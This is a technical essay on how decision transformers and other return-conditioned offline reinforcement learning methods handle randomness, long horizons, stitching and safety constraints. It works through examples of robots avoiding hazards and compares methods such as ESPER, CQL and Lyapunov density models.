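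When asked for a return of 1, the model chooses between the two actions at random, because the data contain equally many examples of each with that return. It succeeds half the time, although always taking the better action would succeed 90 per cent of the time. When asked for a return of 0, it takes the worse action in 99 per cent of cases. The data contain no other returns to ask for. Less noise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the better action succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the worse action 1 per cent, but the behaviour policy takes the better action in only 1 per cent of episodes. A model asked for a return of 1 still succeeds only half the time.

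Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) tested this problem in *Dichotomy of Control* with 1,000 recorded choices and several noise levels. Return conditioning favoured neither action at any noise level, as the theory predicts, and nor did plain imitation of the successful episodes. Something similar could happen to a robot whose operators rarely used the safest manoeuvre. Even if that manoeuvre nearly always worked, the data could contain just as many successes from a common but unreliable one.

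### How high is too high?

In the last example, requesting a return of 1 still raised the success rate, from 18 per cent under the behaviour policy to 50 per cent under the conditioned model. Russo proves more generally that if success is a yes-or-no outcome and is exactly what the user cares about, a policy that perfectly matches the actions in successful episodes succeeds at least as often as the behaviour policy.

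Numerical returns can have the same guarantee if the chance of labelling an episode a success reflects the average return. Russo's construction rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each episode as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. In the careful-and-fast data, this marks 80 per cent of careful runs and 70 per cent of fast runs. A model that imitates the marked episodes takes the careful action 53 per cent of the time. Its average reward rises only slightly, from 7.5 to 7.53, and its crash rate falls only from 15 to 14 per cent.

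Repeating the update can make up for its small steps. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under mild conditions, repeated updates of this kind converge to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took. In the example, bringing the fast action below 1 per cent takes 35 rounds. In tasks with several steps, each round also needs the expected returns of the previous round's policy, which a decision transformer trained once on fixed recordings does not have.

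An alternative is to use a single round but count only high returns as success. Russo tests this on a hypothetical choice among 100 actions. Ninety-nine are erratic, with an average reward of 0.5 and most outcomes close to 0 or 1, while the other reliably earns about 0.9. Raising the threshold for success helps at first, because the reliable action exceeds a moderately high threshold far more consistently than the others.

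Beyond some point, asking for a higher return stops helping and starts to hurt. The reliable action returns more than 0.99 only about 1.5 per cent of the time, while a typical erratic action does so about 6 per cent of the time. Conditioning on a return above 0.99 therefore favours the erratic actions, and the new policy does worse than the behaviour policy. A decision transformer matches a specific return rather than a minimum, but it faces the same trade-off.

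Requesting more than the theoretical maximum, as is usual, is at the risky end of this range. Some newer methods choose the target automatically, but this is not necessarily safer. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a second model to estimate the highest return that the data contain from each state, and request that return at every step. The method is designed for stitching, which means combining good parts of different recordings, and it suits deterministic tasks. On the careful-and-fast data, it would request 10 and select the fast action. They prove that this target does at least as well as any ordinary consistent one, but the theorem cannot extend to such data, where requesting 8 earns more.

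### Conditioning on averages

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) argue against return conditioning in random environments. In their gambling task, the behaviour policy chooses equally often among three actions. The first always earns 1. The second earns 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5, and the third is worse still. Among the recordings with a return of 1, two-thirds took the first action and one-third took the second. A model asked for a return of 1 copies this mixture and earns −0.17 on average. In 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still lists this weakness among the method's fundamental limitations.

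Paster and colleagues prove exactly which requests a model can achieve reliably. Let I(τ) be whatever label the training procedure attaches to trajectory τ, such as its return. A model trained on unlimited data can achieve the label z every time if and only if

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z)=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1}).$$

Once the past states and actions are known, the label must add no information about what the environment will do next. A return of 8 meets this condition, but a return of 10 does not. The probability of a crash after the fast action is 0.3, and it drops to 0 once we know that the episode returned 10.

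Their method, ESPER, replaces the return with a label designed to pass the test. It works in three stages:

1. One network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. Training rewards clusters that help to predict the robot's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict the next state. The clusters should therefore reflect what the robot did and contain no information about its luck.
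2. ESPER computes the average return of each cluster.
3. A decision transformer trains as usual, except that each step's label is the average return of its cluster, not the return of its own episode.

In the careful-and-fast example, the ideal clusters are the two actions. All careful runs get the label 8, and all fast runs get the label 7, including the 350 that earned 10. The highest return that can be requested is now 8, and requesting it selects the careful action.

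Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling task, Connect Four and a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048. The Connect Four opponent plays perfectly, except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games come from a nearly perfect player and half from one that always plays in that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. In 2048, new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's average return at its best setting, and the maximum is 1 in every task. CQL is the critic-based method from the earlier comparisons.

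| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (but see below) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives inconsistent results for the decision transformer in Connect Four. Its results table lists 0.8, but its text gives a maximum of 0.2, which corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of games. The lower figure seems more likely, since a simpler network scored 0.24 in the same experiment. In 2048, the return-conditioned model did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000, whereas ESPER's achieved returns moved closer to the requested ones as the amount of data grew.

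ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. Yang and colleagues add that it does not handle randomness in the rewards, and that it merges different behaviours whose average returns happen to be equal. Merging matters for safety because if a reckless behaviour and a careful one both average 8, they get the same label and the model imitates both.

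Removing luck also doesn't supply the missing cost signal. If the fast action succeeded 90 per cent of the time, its average return would be 9, and ESPER would correctly rate it above the careful action. A model asked for the highest return would then choose the fast action, and the robot would crash in one episode out of ten.

Yang and colleagues' method conditions on a learned summary of the future. A penalty removes information about random rewards or transitions from the summary, and a separate network estimates the average return for each possible summary. They tested the method on FrozenLake, a grid world where the player slips sideways at random, using 100 recorded episodes. When 30 per cent of the recorded actions were random, the decision transformer did about as well as the new method. When 70 per cent were random, it did hardly better than plain imitation, while the new method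 still learned a reasonable policy.

### Are robot tasks deterministic enough?

Defenders of return conditioning can reply that robotics tasks involve little luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that deterministic tasks with varied starting states are a rich setting that suits problems like robotics. Paster and colleagues accept that the usual walking and Atari benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so. In their runs on the nine D4RL walking datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the decision transformer 62.7, as there was little luck for ESPER to remove.

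Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) give this reply formal support in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*. They study methods that alternate between collecting data and conditioning on outcomes, and treat the decision transformer as essentially the first round. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that behaviour is close to optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. But they also describe a random environment in which performance jumps after an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities. Their analysis does not cover limited data or imperfect networks.

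Experiments with noisy motors partly support the reply. Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the actions of simulated robots and found that their method generally beat the decision transformer, especially on robots that are harder to control, such as a humanoid. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests with *ACT*, a method that labels each action by how far its estimated value exceeds the average in that state. The decision transformer was fairly robust, though worse than ACT. Imitating the top 10 per cent of trajectories was much more fragile, and its scores fell sharply as training went on. In the game 2048, however, the decision transformer settled on a poor policy, while ACT reached a 100 per cent success rate.

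The difference between walking and 2048 probably comes from how chance affects the return. If 1,000 independent disturbances each change the reward by about 0.1, their effects mostly cancel and the total changes by only about 3, so a high return is good evidence of skill. But a single crash that ends the episode can remove most of the return. Selection by luck can therefore be weak in a very noisy task and strong in an almost noiseless one where only the crash is left to chance.

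Sensor noise can introduce luck into a task even when the physics is deterministic. The robot from the first section needs 0.5 metres to stop. If its distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres in either direction, a reading of 0.5 means the true distance is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres, and braking then fails about half the time. If entering the hazard ends the episode, the recordings in which the robot braked at a reading of 0.5 and still earned a high return are those in which it had more room than the sensor showed. From these recordings, the model learns to brake too late when asked for a high return. Including several past readings in the input would reduce the error, provided the errors differ from one reading to the next.

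Other people and machines are a more serious difficulty, and Paster and colleagues expect them to be the largest source of randomness in the real world. Suppose a car merges into a short gap, which works if the driver behind brakes. In most recordings of quick merges with high returns, that driver did brake, but the model can't control whether the next one will. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most sequence models for decision-making were developed for deterministic environments, so they struggle with problems like autonomous driving.

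Hidden state can be harmless or more harmful than chance, depending on who could see it. Suppose the floor is sometimes wet and the robot has no sensor for this. If the robot has already skidded a little, the last 20 steps of history may reveal the wet floor, making what happens next more predictable. If the first sign is a skid into the hazard, the wet floor has the same effect as the 30 per cent chance of a crash in the earlier example.

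But suppose a human operator made the recordings, could see the floor, and drove fast only when it was dry. Then every fast run in the data succeeded. Averaging over clusters doesn't help, because the average return of the fast runs is 10. Yang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply either, since it assumes that an action has the same mix of outcomes in the recordings as in the environment. The robot will drive fast on wet floors too, and the data contain no example of what happens when it does.

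## Why do long tasks make later danger harder to learn?

Chen and colleagues presented the decision transformer partly as a way to avoid short-sighted behavior. A conventional critic learns about distant events slowly because each update passes information back only one step. A decision transformer does not discount future reward, and its attention can link two distant events directly if both are in its context window.

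Their main evidence comes from a small grid world called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward of 1 only if the agent picked up the key. All the recordings come from agents that acted at random. The table gives success rates for two dataset sizes.

| Method | 1,000 recordings | 10,000 recordings |
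|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Imitating successful episodes only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| CQL (critic-based) | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Imitating all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Acting at random | 3.1% | 3.1% |

This is good evidence that a decision transformer can learn the importance of an early action from a reward that arrives much later, though attention may not be the reason. The return-to-go at the first step equals the final outcome, so training directly pairs a label of 1 or 0 with the steps where the agent went to the key or ignored it. Imitating only the successful episodes works equally well without return labels. However, when Chen and colleagues trained a version to predict the outcome, its attention concentrated on when the agent picked up the key or reached the door.

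An early mistake that leads to a crash much later has the same structure as forgetting the key in Key-to-Door, so a decision transformer could learn to avoid it if the crash lowers the return. But two other features of Key-to-Door made learning easier. About 31 of every 1,000 random episodes succeed, so the data contain complete examples of what to do. The model's window also covered the whole episode, whereas in the walking and Atari experiments it covered 20 to 50 steps.

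### Long successes are rare

Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task in which complete successes almost never occur. An episode has H steps and begins with a choice between two routes. On the better route, one action earns a reward of 1 each time, but the behaviour policy takes it 10 per cent of the time. On the worse route, the corresponding action earns 0.5, and the behaviour policy takes it 50 per cent of the time. On either route, the agent stops earning rewards as soon as it takes the other action.

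The better route can earn about twice as much, but a request for a modest return favours the worse one. The probability of a return of k is 0.5 × 0.25ᵏ after the worse first choice and 0.5 × 0.1ᵏ after the better one. For k = 5, the first probability is nearly 100 times the second. Only returns above H/2 are out of reach of the worse route. To earn such a return, the behaviour policy has to take an action it rarely takes at least H/2 times in a row, so

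$$P_\beta(g>H/2)\ \le\ 10^{-H/2}.$$

For H = 20, this is at most one episode in 10 billion, while the whole DSRL benchmark has about 75,000 trajectories. But the individual actions are common. 500 recordings of the better route would contain about 50 examples of the rewarded action, and a method that learned from single steps would need only those examples.

A milder version of the problem can arise in an ordinary safety task. Suppose a robot has to pass 20 hazards. At each one, the human operator steers carefully 70 per cent of the time, and careless steering always causes a collision. The reward is −1 per collision, so the return does reflect safety. For each number of collisions, the table shows how many of 10,000 recordings would have that number, and how often a model that fitted the data perfectly would steer carefully at the first hazard when asked for that number.

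| Collisions requested | Matching recordings | Careful steering at the first hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the average) | 1,916 | 70% |
| 3 | 716 | 85% |
| 1 | 68 | 95% |
| 0 | 8 | 100% |

About 7,000 of the 10,000 recordings show the robot passing the first hazard safely, but only eight match the condition of fully safe behaviour, so the model has only those eight to learn from at that hazard under that condition.

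Less extreme requests have more data behind them, but they become less useful as the task gets longer, because a total over many decisions contains very little information about any one of them. With 20 hazards, a request one standard deviation safer than average means about 4 collisions instead of 6, and careful steering rises from 70 to 80 per cent. With 1,000 hazards, it means about 286 collisions instead of 300, and careful steering rises only to 71.4 per cent.

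### Errors in rarely visited states

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' first theorem, which concerns chance, assumes unlimited data. Their Theorem 2 covers the additional loss from limited data and an imperfect fit. Let π_f be the policy that unlimited data would produce for the target f, and let π̂_f be the policy of the trained model. Then

$$J(\pi_f)-J(\hat\pi_f)\ \le\ \frac{C_f}{\alpha_f}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}.$$

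L is the model's average error on the recorded states, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true action frequencies and the model's probabilities. At least a fraction α_f of the recordings that pass through each state go on to earn the target return. C_f is the largest ratio between how often π_f visits a state and how often the behaviour policy does.

The ratio C_f matters because training averages the error over the recorded states. Suppose the robot spent 0.1 per cent of its recorded time in a narrow passage between two hazards, but the conditioned policy would spend 5 per cent of its time there. C_f is then at least 50. A model that steers badly in the passage and perfectly elsewhere would have a low training error, because so little of the data comes from the passage, but it would steer badly in 5 per cent of deployed steps.

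This bound grows with the square of the episode length, as the bound for plain imitation does, because a wrong action can change every state that follows. The proof limits how far the states visited by the two policies can differ, so the same bound holds for total cost if the cost per step is at most 1.

With C_f = 10, α_f = 0.01 and 1,000-step episodes, L would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to guarantee a shortfall of at most a tenth of the maximum return. With 20-step episodes, L could be 2,500 times larger. Neither figure is realistic, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in either case, though a real model may do far better than the bound. In the version of the theorem for a dataset of N trajectories, the data-dependent part of the bound shrinks with the fourth root of N, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether this rate is the best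 possible.

### How long tasks affect different methods

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested the coverage problem in a simulation of a point moving on a plane. Each step in a central goal region earned 1, and each step in a ring around it earned −1. They recorded 100 random walks of 400 steps that drifted towards the top right. A walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few walks, if any, had a positive return. Neither the decision transformer nor RvS, the simpler return-conditioned network, learned to earn a positive return. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, both did well after training on the same walks, though not as well as IQL, which uses a critic.

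Long tasks can be even harder for critics. Bhargava and colleagues compared methods on human demonstrations from Robomimic, a benchmark of simulated robot arms. The table shows the methods' average success rates on three tasks, using demonstrations from the most and the least skilled people.

| Demonstrations | Average length | Decision transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skilled operator | 105 steps | 83.1% | 45.6% | 91.3% |
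| Least skilled operators | 269 steps | 52.4% | 5.8% | 59.5% |

Skill and length change together in this comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of length. But Bhargava and colleagues expect long trajectories to harm critics' performance more, especially when reward comes only at the end, because critics must pass values back through more steps. When they ordered four tasks by length and mixed random behaviour into the data, the decision transformer handled the longer tasks best.

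These results are compatible with the exponential example. All the human demonstrations had the same return, so complete successes were plentiful. Return conditioning performs worse in long tasks when such successes are rare, while a critic performs worse when information has to pass back through many steps. In a separate test, Bhargava and colleagues trained on only the highest-return part of the D4RL walking data. CQL reached its best score with about 5 per cent of the data, but the decision transformer needed about 20 per cent.

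Omori and colleagues argue that when the only reward is success or failure at the end, the return label only marks which trajectories succeeded, so one could just as well discard the failures. On two Robomimic tasks with machine-generated data, a policy trained to imitate only successful trajectories succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the decision transformer. Like the decision transformer, this simpler method needs data that includes complete successful trajectories.

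### Joining a safe start to a safe finish

When no single recording is safe throughout, a learner may still be able to combine the safe parts of several. Suppose there are two recordings of a robot that drives down one of two lanes to a junction and leaves by one of two exits. One lane and one exit lead through a hazard that stops all progress, so each hazardous half of the journey earns 0, while each safe half earns 5.

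| Recording | Lane | Exit | Return-to-go at the start | Return-to-go at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe (5) | hazardous (0) | 5 | 0 |
| B | hazardous (0) | safe (5) | 5 | 5 |

The best journey takes the safe lane and the safe exit and earns 10, but no recording matches a target of 10. When the target is 5, the model chooses each lane half the time. If it chooses the safe lane, it earns 5 and the remaining target falls to 0. The only recording that matches this target at the junction is A, in which the robot leaves through the hazard, so the model does the same. If it chooses the hazardous lane, it reproduces recording B, so the robot drives through exactly one hazard in both cases.

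Dynamic programming, the method behind most critics, finds the better route because it assigns values to individual states instead of matching whole episodes. In a deterministic task, it works backwards with

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where s′ is the next state. The safe exit is worth 5 and the hazardous exit 0, so the junction is worth 5. The safe lane is then worth 5 + 5 = 10 and the hazardous lane 0 + 5 = 5. Choosing the higher value each time gives the safe lane and then the safe exit. This is *stitching*, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still called it the central limitation of decision transformers in August 2026.

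Stitching can be unsafe if the two recordings only appear to share a state. Suppose robot A reaches the junction at 1 metre per second and robot B at 0.3, and the safe exit has a sharp bend. If the state omits speed, the calculation will wrongly count the safe exit as available to robot A, which is moving too fast to make the bend.

A user could raise the target back to 5 at the junction. A network that receives only the current state would then take the safe exit. But a decision transformer also receives the recent history, and no recording combines the safe lane with a remaining return of 5. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a similar case with a moving point. In some recordings, the point went from the start straight past the turn that led to the goal. In others, it began elsewhere and reached the goal. RvS did almost as well as the critic-based methods, but the decision transformer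 failed completely and kept going straight. When they added recordings that led away from the useful junction, RvS also failed, and one of the critic-based methods more or less failed too.

Chen and colleagues suggested that history helps a decision transformer in Atari by revealing which policy produced the episode. In this test, the same information kept the point on the path of a single recording.

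Bhargava and colleagues found that the decision transformer had a similar weakness in a maze task. With reward only at the goal, CQL scored 19.9 and the decision transformer 6.7. With more frequent reward, CQL scored 49.6 and the decision transformer 27.9.

Some evidence counts against drawing such a sharp line between methods. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that trajectories in realistic tasks almost never pass through exactly the same state, so any method has to generalise between similar states. They tested this with an agent that moves boxes on a grid. In one setting, the agent practised moving boxes between adjacent quarters and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. A method based on dynamic programming succeeded almost every time with one box but never with four, often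 because it left boxes in arrangements that had not come up in training. Methods that learned from whole-episode outcomes did badly even with one box.

In an easier setting, where the solution stayed within familiar arrangements, several whole-episode methods also combined what they had learned, and did so better with larger networks. These agents collected 500 million steps of their own experience and used critics, so it is unclear how far these results apply to a decision transformer trained on a few thousand recordings.

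### Can better targets restore stitching?

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang et al.) lists several modifications meant to help decision transformers stitch together parts of different trajectories, including intermediate waypoints, an adjustable history length and return labels recomputed with a learned critic. A shorter history helps because the model can ignore how it reached a state where trajectories meet.

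Liu and colleagues give a proof. At every step, their basic method, described in the previous section, requests the highest return recorded from the current state. In the lane example, it requests 5 at the start and again at the junction. The robot now always takes the safe exit, but it still chooses the hazardous lane half the time because both lanes have the label 5.

To correct the labels as well, they propose going through each recording backwards and replacing the return-to-go with

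$$\tilde g_h^{\,k}=\max\{\,r_h+f^*_{k-1}(s_{h+1}),\ \ r_h+\tilde g_{h+1}^{\,k}\,\}.$$

Here k is the number of passes through the data, h is the step, and f*ₖ₋₁ is the highest label at the next state after the previous pass. One pass changes recording A's starting label to 5 + 5 = 10 and leaves recording B's at 5. A request for 10 then selects the safe lane. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment with H steps, H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only actions from the data. The theorem assumes that the learner knows every trajectory the behaviour policy could produce.

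So the method can recover stitching in principle, but it has become very close to dynamic programming. The problem of luck also remains, and Liu and colleagues leave open how to handle random environments.

The basic method raised the decision transformer's score from 59.2 to about 72 on a small ant maze, but only from 0 to between 1.4 and 3.4 on two medium-sized mazes. When Liu and colleagues added a learned critic to the training, the score on one of the medium mazes rose to about 50.

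### Memory and foresight

A decision transformer with a 20-step window receives at most 2 per cent of a 1,000-step episode as input. Suppose a robot damages a brake at step 100. At step 500, the window covers steps 481 to 500, so the damage can affect the choice of action only through the current state or the remaining target. If the state includes a measurement of braking performance, the model can use it to account for the damage. If the damage slowed the robot down, the remaining target will be higher, but a wrong turn could also have raised it, so the target alone doesn't identify the damage.

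This is a limit on memory, and a longer window can help with it. Foresight is a separate problem, and *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure for each. *Memory length* is the number of recent observations that a policy's choice of action depends on. *Credit assignment length* is the number of future steps over which one must add up rewards before the best action has a higher total than the others.

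A robot approaching a hazard may need no memory, because the current state includes its speed and distance. But braking and coasting have the same cost until the robot reaches the hazard, so learning which is safer requires accounting for costs at least that far ahead. Key-to-Door is an extreme case. Ni and colleagues estimate that the best policy needs only a short memory, but the benefit of picking up the key appears only at the end of the episode.

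Ni and colleagues tested transformers in agents that learn by trial and error. The transformers could use observations from 1,500 steps earlier, but they did not improve long-term credit assignment. Decision transformers differ from these agents because they get information about the distant future from the return label. Still, the result is a reason not to expect the architecture alone to account for distant outcomes. A longer window adds past steps to the input, but the future is still represented by a single number. An estimate of which states the policy will visit can also be short-sighted for other reasons.

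Longer windows also have drawbacks. Bhargava and colleagues found that including any history beyond the current step did not help on the D4RL walking tasks. In Atari, performance peaked with a 64-step window and then declined, probably because the model began to memorise particular trajectories.

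## What does it mean to call the model's state-occupancy estimate myopic?

A plain decision transformer outputs an action but doesn't predict which states will follow. To find out which states the policy will visit, one has to run it or add a component that predicts them. Han and colleagues added such a component, used it to estimate the policy's occupancy measure (how often it visits each state-action pair), and described the estimate as myopic. That could mean one of three things, each with a different remedy: the estimate is wrong about the distant future, it covers too few steps, or even an accurate occupancy is the wrong thing to judge an action by.

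### From actions to imagined trajectories

The added component is the decoder of a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to generate realistic data from a short list of partly random numbers. Here the decoder predicts the next state from the transformer's internal representation of the current step, so it serves as a *world model*, a learned substitute for the environment.

A program can then generate trajectories without moving a robot:

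1. The transformer receives a starting state and outputs an action.
2. The decoder predicts the next state.
3. The program appends this prediction to the sequence as if a sensor had measured it, and the transformer outputs the next action.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 produces an *imagined trajectory*. The estimated occupancy, ρ̂, uses the usual definition but replaces the real transitions with the decoder's predictions. In practice, the sum can include only a finite number of future steps. In PointGoal1, the task of driving to a goal among hazards, a state almost never repeats exactly, so the estimate is a density that is higher where more imagined trajectories pass.

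Han and colleagues convert this density into an *energy*,

$$E(s,a)=-\log\hat\rho^{\pi}(s,a),$$

so that common state-action pairs have low energy and rare ones have high energy.

### The claim and the figure behind it

Han and colleagues write that the decision transformer's occupancy measure is myopic over long horizons, "deeming current actions as probable without sufficient consideration of future risks". They illustrate this with one layout of PointGoal1, which has eight fixed hazards, one movable vase and a goal, according to their conference poster.

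The figure includes two maps of the floor. One shows the estimated occupancy at each point, averaged over four directions of movement, and the other shows a score that also accounts for the rarest state the robot would have to pass through later. Directions that lead into clusters of hazards stand out clearly on the score map, but the boundaries of these areas are blurred on the occupancy map. The figure also shows the plain decision transformer's route, which passes through a hazard, and the route produced with Han and colleagues' correction, which reaches the goal without touching one.

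Neither version received any cost labels. Han and colleagues still expect density to help identify danger because, they say, the recordings come from experts that had learned to avoid hazards. A state inside a hazard should then be rare in the data and have high energy.

### Why a few steps can mislead

Suppose a robot can take one of two five-step paths, with the following relative densities. Energies use natural logarithms.

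| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, density | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Path A, energy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Path B, density | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Path B, energy | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Over the first three steps, path A looks better than path B because its worst energy is 0.5, compared with 1.6 for path B. Over all five steps, path A's worst energy is 4.6, while path B's is still 1.6. Path A starts on a busy route but ends somewhere the recorded robots almost never went.

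A calculation that covers all five steps can still hide the bad final step by averaging them. The average energies are almost equal, at 1.47 for path A and 1.45 for path B, and the average density still favours path A by 0.42 to 0.24. The final step dominates only if the calculation keeps the worst value.

Discounting also gives late events little weight, as in the first section. Even with γ = 0.99, a visit 300 steps from now has a weight of only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

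The estimate also has a more basic problem, which would remain even if it were exact and undiscounted. The occupancy of a state-action pair measures how often the policy reaches that pair, not what happens afterwards, so a pair can have high occupancy even if it leads to an unsafe state.

### Carrying later trouble back to the present

In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to account for the future. They started from a common precaution in learned control: forbidding actions that are rare in the training data, where a learned model is unreliable. They point out that this precaution is greedy, because a common action can still lead to a state from which every available action is rare.

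Their solution borrows from control theory, where a *Lyapunov function* assigns each state a number that a suitable controller can always keep from rising. A *Lyapunov density model* assigns such a number G to each state-action pair. To compute it, one sets G equal to the energy E everywhere and then repeatedly applies the update

$$G(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ \max\Big\{E(s,a),\ \gamma\min_{a'}G(s',a')\Big\},$$

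where s′ is the state that follows. The inner minimum is the lowest value the robot can achieve by acting well from the next state onwards. The outer maximum keeps whichever is worse, the present energy or that best achievable future. Kang and colleagues take E from the density of the training data, whereas Han and colleagues take it from the imagined occupancy.

For path A, with γ = 1 and no way to leave the path after the first step, the updates give:

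| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| After 1 update | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| After 2 updates | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| After 3 updates | 1.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| After 4 updates | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Each update carries the high energy back one step, until it is included in the first action's value. If path A had an exit at step 3 onto a road whose energy never exceeded 1.5, the exit would give the minimum, and the value at step 1 would settle at 1.5. The calculation has the same form as the test for feasible states in the first section, but it uses rarity instead of rule-breaking.

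Kang and colleagues prove that if G is correct and below some limit now, the robot can keep G below that limit forever. Discounting weakens this guarantee. With γ = 0.99, an energy of 4.6 that is 300 steps ahead counts as 0.23, which is less than the energy of path A's first step. They used γ = 1 in experiments with a hopping robot and a lunar lander, and γ = 0.9 for a simulated patient with diabetes.

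A longer planning window cannot replace G, because Kang and colleagues prove that for any fixed window, there is a dataset on which it is too short. For a window of three steps, imagine a robot on a number line that starts at 0 and earns more the further right it moves. In half the recordings, it goes left to −3 and stops. In the other half, it goes right to 3, where it picks one of 100 actions at random. Every move on the way to either end has a density of 1/8, but each action at 3 has a density of only 1/800. A planner that checks density for three steps goes right, because it finds no low-density action within its window. After that, the data contain only moves to the right, so the planner cannot turn back without choosing an action that was never recorded. A planner constrained by G avoids this by going left at the start.

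The planner in this example uses the exact dynamics and densities. It is myopic only because it checks density over a fixed number of steps, so a similar failure in a decision transformer would not by itself be evidence of a fault in the transformer or its world model.

In simulation, Kang and colleagues compared constraints based on G, on density alone and on disagreement among several learned models. The planner looked one step ahead in every case, and the constraint based on G performed best on all three tasks.

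### What the PointGoal1 maps can establish

The score on Han and colleagues' second map is a variant of G. It is the lowest worst-case energy the robot can achieve from the current pair onward, minus the energy of that pair. It would be 4.6 − 0.5 = 4.1 at the start of path A and 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 at the start of path B. A high score means that the current pair is common but leads to a rare one.

Both maps come from the same estimate ρ̂, which is the score's only source of information. If the imagined trajectories were badly wrong about the future, the score would be wrong too. But the score map identifies the directions that lead to hazards. So, at least in this layout, the imagined trajectories seem to contain usable information about later hazards, which the density at a single point does not show.

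The figure also doesn't compare the occupancy map with a count of where the robot actually goes, so we can't tell from it whether the map is wrong. In Han and colleagues' tests, the plain decision transformer incurred some cost in 88 per cent of PointGoal1 episodes. An accurate occupancy map for such a policy should have substantial density inside the hazards, so the blurred boundaries may be correct for a policy that often drives through them.

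The figure is reasonable evidence that a high present density predicts later danger poorly. Readers will most easily take "myopic" to mean that the transformer predicts its own future badly, but the figure is much weaker evidence for that.

### Does a longer window help?

Han and colleagues calculate energy over three time steps by default. With γ = 0.99, the first three steps account for only 3 per cent of the total weight in the discounted occupancy. According to *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), a model that predicts one step at a time needs 299 steps to cover 95 per cent of that weight. PointGoal1 episodes last up to 1,000 steps.

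Han and colleagues tried windows of 1, 3 and 10 steps on three tasks and found that lengthening the window did not consistently make the corrected policy safer. Longer windows should have helped if the short window were the main problem. The 10-step window gave the lowest cost in CarGoal1 but the highest in PointGoal1, the task they use to illustrate short-sightedness.

The poster calls the three-step setting "decisive", while the paper's appendix concludes that a longer window brings no noticeable improvement. The evidence fits the appendix better, because the differences between settings were small. In PointGoal1, the cost at the default setting had a standard deviation of 0.15 across training runs and cost thresholds, so some of the variation may be noise.

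Still, the experiment doesn't rule out a problem with the window. Even 10 steps cover less than a tenth of the discounted weight, so all three settings are short. If the danger is typically 50 steps away, none of them would include it. Alternatively, a longer window may include more of the danger but add errors from the world model that cancel the benefit.

### Is common the same as safe?

Everything so far concerns rare states, but a safety limit concerns costly ones. Han and colleagues connect the two with a condition that defines the region they treat as safe. With κ for the cost threshold, C_max for the highest possible cost of one step and D for the coverage constant from the first section, it is

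$$\hat\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa}{C_{\max}\,D}.$$

They call this a conservative sufficient condition for meeting the cost limit.

Part of the reasoning is sound, but only if the policy already meets the cost limit κ, which has not been shown. Expected cost is the sum of occupancy times cost over all state-action pairs, so if the policy meets the limit, no single pair can contribute more than κ. Any pair with an occupancy above κ/C_max must then have a cost below C_max, which means zero if costs are always 0 or 1.

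In the three-state robot example from the first section, the test counts the hazard as safe only if the robot enters it often enough. The robot took the shortcut in a quarter of episodes, which gave the hazard an occupancy of 0.225. With κ = 0.2, C_max = 1 and D = 1, the threshold is 0.2, so the hazard counts as part of the safe region. If the robot takes the shortcut in only a fifth of episodes, the hazard's occupancy falls to 0.18, so the test excludes it.

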